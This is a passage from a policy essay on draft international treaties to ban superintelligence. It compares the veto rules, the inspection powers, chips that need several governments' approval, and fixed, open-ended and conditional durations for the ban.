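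The September draft has a weaker safeguard. Once the lower limit lapsed, a developer could report a run of 10²⁴ FLOP and start it if the agency had not responded within 30 days. The agency could extend its review as often as it liked, or pause a run that produced worrying results, but its staff would have to act in time. A data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at half their peak speed could finish such a run in just over two days.

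The director-general's emergency powers also cover two subjects on which inspectors have no such say: the largest group of chips that anyone may keep outside a monitored site, and the kinds of AI research that the treaty restricts. Both drafts set the chip limit at the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025. If the director-general tightened either rule and one power vetoed the change, whatever the change had banned would become legal again.

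Neither draft's emergency clause specifies whether the director-general could issue the same change again on the 31st day. In the September draft, dismissing the director-general takes two-thirds of the votes, so six members of a full council could protect a director-general who kept renewing a limit that the other nine had rejected. In the November draft, either power could veto the renewed limit, but both would have to agree to dismiss the director-general.

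### What the veto protects

A veto over lowering the limit mainly protects the countries that a lower limit would hurt. Most members of the September council would have no company close to the limit, so they would lose little by lowering it. The United States and China would lose the most, and they might suspect that some votes to lower it were motivated more by trade or rivalry than by safety. Protecting countries in this position is the usual reason for a strict voting rule, and it is a good reason here.

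A veto can also protect the ban. Under the September draft, the director-general could propose raising the limit to 10²⁶ FLOP, and six votes could again be enough to pass it. A treaty meant to prevent human extinction should probably not be that easy to loosen. Under the November draft, both powers would have to agree to the change, which Scher and colleagues consider an advantage because it makes the treaty more resistant to short-term pressure.

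However, a power that wanted more capable AI could veto every reduction and wait for training methods to improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would fit under the 10²⁴ limit in just over four years. The drafts therefore restrict research on better algorithms, though Scher and colleagues admit that such restrictions are controversial and normally a bad idea. Scheduled reductions like the ozone treaty's would also help, because a veto would not stop them.

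The veto over inspections is the hardest to defend. Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on those of the chemical weapons convention but reverse the default, so that an inspection goes ahead only if both the United States and China approve. Either country could therefore block an inspection of a data centre on its own territory. It could also veto a finding that it had broken the agreement, the kind of veto Baruch wanted to prevent in 1946.

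The draft still lets any party with "credible evidence" that another is trying to build superintelligence take "protective actions" on its own. These can include sabotage and military strikes, but must be a last resort except in emergencies. The council reviews such an action afterwards, but the country that carried it out could veto any criticism. As Acheson expected in 1946, the response to a great power's violation would not depend on a vote.

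As a result, a veto could protect a data centre from inspectors but not from an attack. This is dangerous because a government that cannot inspect a site has to rely on its intelligence services, which may be wrong. The two powers could keep their vetoes over limits and give them up over inspections. In a council of two, a majority requires both members, so giving up the veto would mean letting either one order an inspection. The draft already limits inspections in each country to 20 a year, which would keep either side from using them to harass the other.

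The November draft offers countries other than the United States and China very little. The council may invite some of them to its discussions, and any party can suggest an amendment, but the council does not have to adopt it. If the United States and China agreed on a change, it would bind a hundred other members without their consent. The two would at least pay the coalition's regular budget. Under the September draft, every party would vote on the budget and the council's membership, and any of them could block an amendment. That veto gives each party too much power, since one small state could prevent the others from correcting a mistake in the treaty's main text.

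### Approval rights built into chips

Governments could also build a voting rule into AI chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, consider chips with a secure processor that enforces an agreed set of rules. For example, a chip might block training above a compute threshold until the model passed certain safety tests. The processor would accept new rules only if enough governments had signed them with their cryptographic keys. As with the split keys in MacAskill's plan, a government could not bypass missing signatures unless it broke the processor's security.

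Aarne and Petrie compare two ways to decide whose signatures count. In the first, a small group of "approvers", mostly major states or blocs, must all sign every change. Each approver therefore has a veto, which makes it hard for anyone to use the chips for political ends but lets the approver most willing to take risks limit how strict new rules can be. In the second, "k of n" voting, a change needs k of the n votes. States could hold different numbers of votes, and even large companies might bargain for some.

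Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to block a change alone. Otherwise, the other members could combine to slow down a type of chip or AI model that mainly one country uses, or refuse to stop until that country shared its technology. Aarne and Petrie doubt that any mechanism could guarantee neutral rules. A state might accept the risk of being outvoted if it did not know whether it or a rival would be in the minority, since a supermajority could also restrain the rival. But the United States and China can already guess that they would be the main targets.

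The paper puts the blocking share at n − k votes, but the correct figure is n − k + 1. If a change needs 10 votes out of 15, a state with five votes leaves the others exactly the 10 they need, so it takes six to block. With 100 votes and a two-thirds rule, k is 67 and the blocking share is 34, so the United States and China could each have one and leave 32 votes for everyone else. As more states demand a blocking share, the rule moves closer to requiring everyone's approval. If five powers each had a blocking share and half of the votes went to other countries, each power would have 10 votes, and a change would need 91 out of 100, so any 10 votes could stop it.

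The chips also need a default for when no new rules are approved. Under Aarne and Petrie's basic plan, each set of rules expires after a fixed period, such as three months, so that nobody can go on using an old version. If the approvers have not agreed on new rules by then, a majority of them can extend the old ones. If no majority does, the chips lock down.

In the example of the lower limit, all the approvers would have to sign before the chips enforced the limit, which is slower than letting a director-general act. But once it was in place, a single approver could not remove it after 30 days, because a majority could keep extending it.

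The extension rule is hard to get right. If all the approvers had to sign an extension, a government that had secretly broken the security on its own chips could refuse to sign and shut down everyone else's chips. If one signature were enough, a government could publicly agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones in its own data centres. Requiring a majority is safer, but with three approvers, two could still threaten to let the third's chips lock.

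A partial solution is to give each chip a permanent set of basic rules to fall back on, which would always allow small computations. States could then accept losing a veto more easily, though Aarne and Petrie think major powers would still refuse if it meant being shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

Vetoes also make the system harder to repair. A government that found a flaw in the chips could exploit it and then refuse to sign the fix. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement would probably be more stable if the chips only reported what they were doing rather than enforcing the rules, mainly because secretly exploiting such a flaw could give one side a long lead. Scher and colleagues mention that chips needing several countries' approval to keep working could discourage withdrawal, but they leave them out of their draft.

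### Unlimited, fixed and conditional bans

Both MIRI drafts have no end date, with a review conference every three years. A party can leave if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice, compared with three under the NPT. During that year it must destroy its large groups of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment or place them under approved control. If it later tries to build superintelligence, the remaining parties may still use force against it.

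Scher and colleagues don't want the ban to last forever, but they think it might have to last for decades because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. They argue that a five-year pause might reduce the danger considerably but might also be too short. With no end date, governments don't have to guess how long the ban should last, and developers can't prepare for the day it expires. Ending the ban early would also be fairly simple under the November draft, provided the United States and China agreed.

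The case against unlimited duration is that the ban could outlast the danger. If researchers solved the safety problem, either power could still keep the ban in place to hold back the other. The world would meanwhile go without the benefits of more capable AI, a drawback that Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Governments that foresee this may refuse to sign, as Koremenos's model predicts.

The ban could also collapse too early. Aarne and Petrie model the choice between keeping an agreement and racing. Suppose a government values the present balance of power at 1, winning the race at 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe at 0. If breaking the agreement first gives it a 75% chance of winning, it can expect 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 from racing, as long as there is no catastrophe. A chance of catastrophe above about 11% makes racing worth less than keeping the agreement, close to the 10% threshold that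 Aarne and Petrie report. At 5%, racing is worth about 1.07, so the government does better by leaving. Safety research that lowers the chance of catastrophe could therefore undermine the ban well before both powers were ready to lift it.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan ControlAI published in 2024, sets its moratorium at 20 years. Governments would use the time to build lasting international institutions and then learn to develop powerful AI safely. With a fixed term, a government knows roughly how much it is giving up, which should make signing easier. Researchers and officials also have a date to work toward.

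But no one can know in advance that 20 years is the right length. If researchers needed 30, the members would have to agree on an extension just when companies and armies were preparing for the end of the ban. If they needed ten, the world would wait another ten for nothing, unless the members agreed to stop early. Twenty years is also long enough for the balance of power between the signatories to change. China depends partly on foreign chip technology today, which gives other countries some leverage over it, but that may no longer be true by the 2040s. A safer version would keep the ban in force after 20 years unless the members voted to end it.

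The third approach is to end the ban when a condition is met. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement, since signed by tens of thousands of people, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. This ties the end of the ban to the reason for having it. It also gives the public a say, which neither of MIRI's drafts does.

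The statement does not specify who decides whether its condition has been met, which is reasonable in a short public appeal but would not work in a treaty. "Broad consensus" also leaves the voting rule open. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The other 62% presumably put the chance lower, which would already have met the condition in 2023 if it required a majority of experts to put the risk below 10%, but not if it required two-thirds.

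An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), does name a judge. It proposes a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, which a future international agency could lift once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build superintelligence safely. The agency would also conduct research on powerful AI, so it would be judging its own work and might be too eager to approve it. The draft leaves the agency's voting rules to later negotiations, so it is unclear whether one sceptical government could keep the ban in place.

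Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for lifting their ban, including strong controls on misuse and a record of several years in which researchers had reliably solved safety problems. The list is in their commentary, not in the treaty, so the United States or China could refuse to lift the ban without giving a reason, even if every condition were met. The treaty could instead have an independent panel judge whether the conditions had been met, and require the council to vote within a few months of a favourable finding. Either country could still veto lifting the ban, but it would have to do so openly and against the panel's advice.
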